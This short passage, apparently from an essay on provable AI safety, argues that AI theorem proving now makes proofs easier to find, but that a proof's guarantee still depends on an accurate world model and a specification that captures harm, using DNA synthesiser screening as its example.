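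In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since passed that level, so finding proofs is less of an obstacle. But the guarantee a proof gives still depends on whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification captures harm. A proof could guarantee that a DNA synthesiser rejects every order containing a listed sequence, but guaranteeing that every order it accepts is harmless would require a model that predicts what any possible sequence does in a living body.
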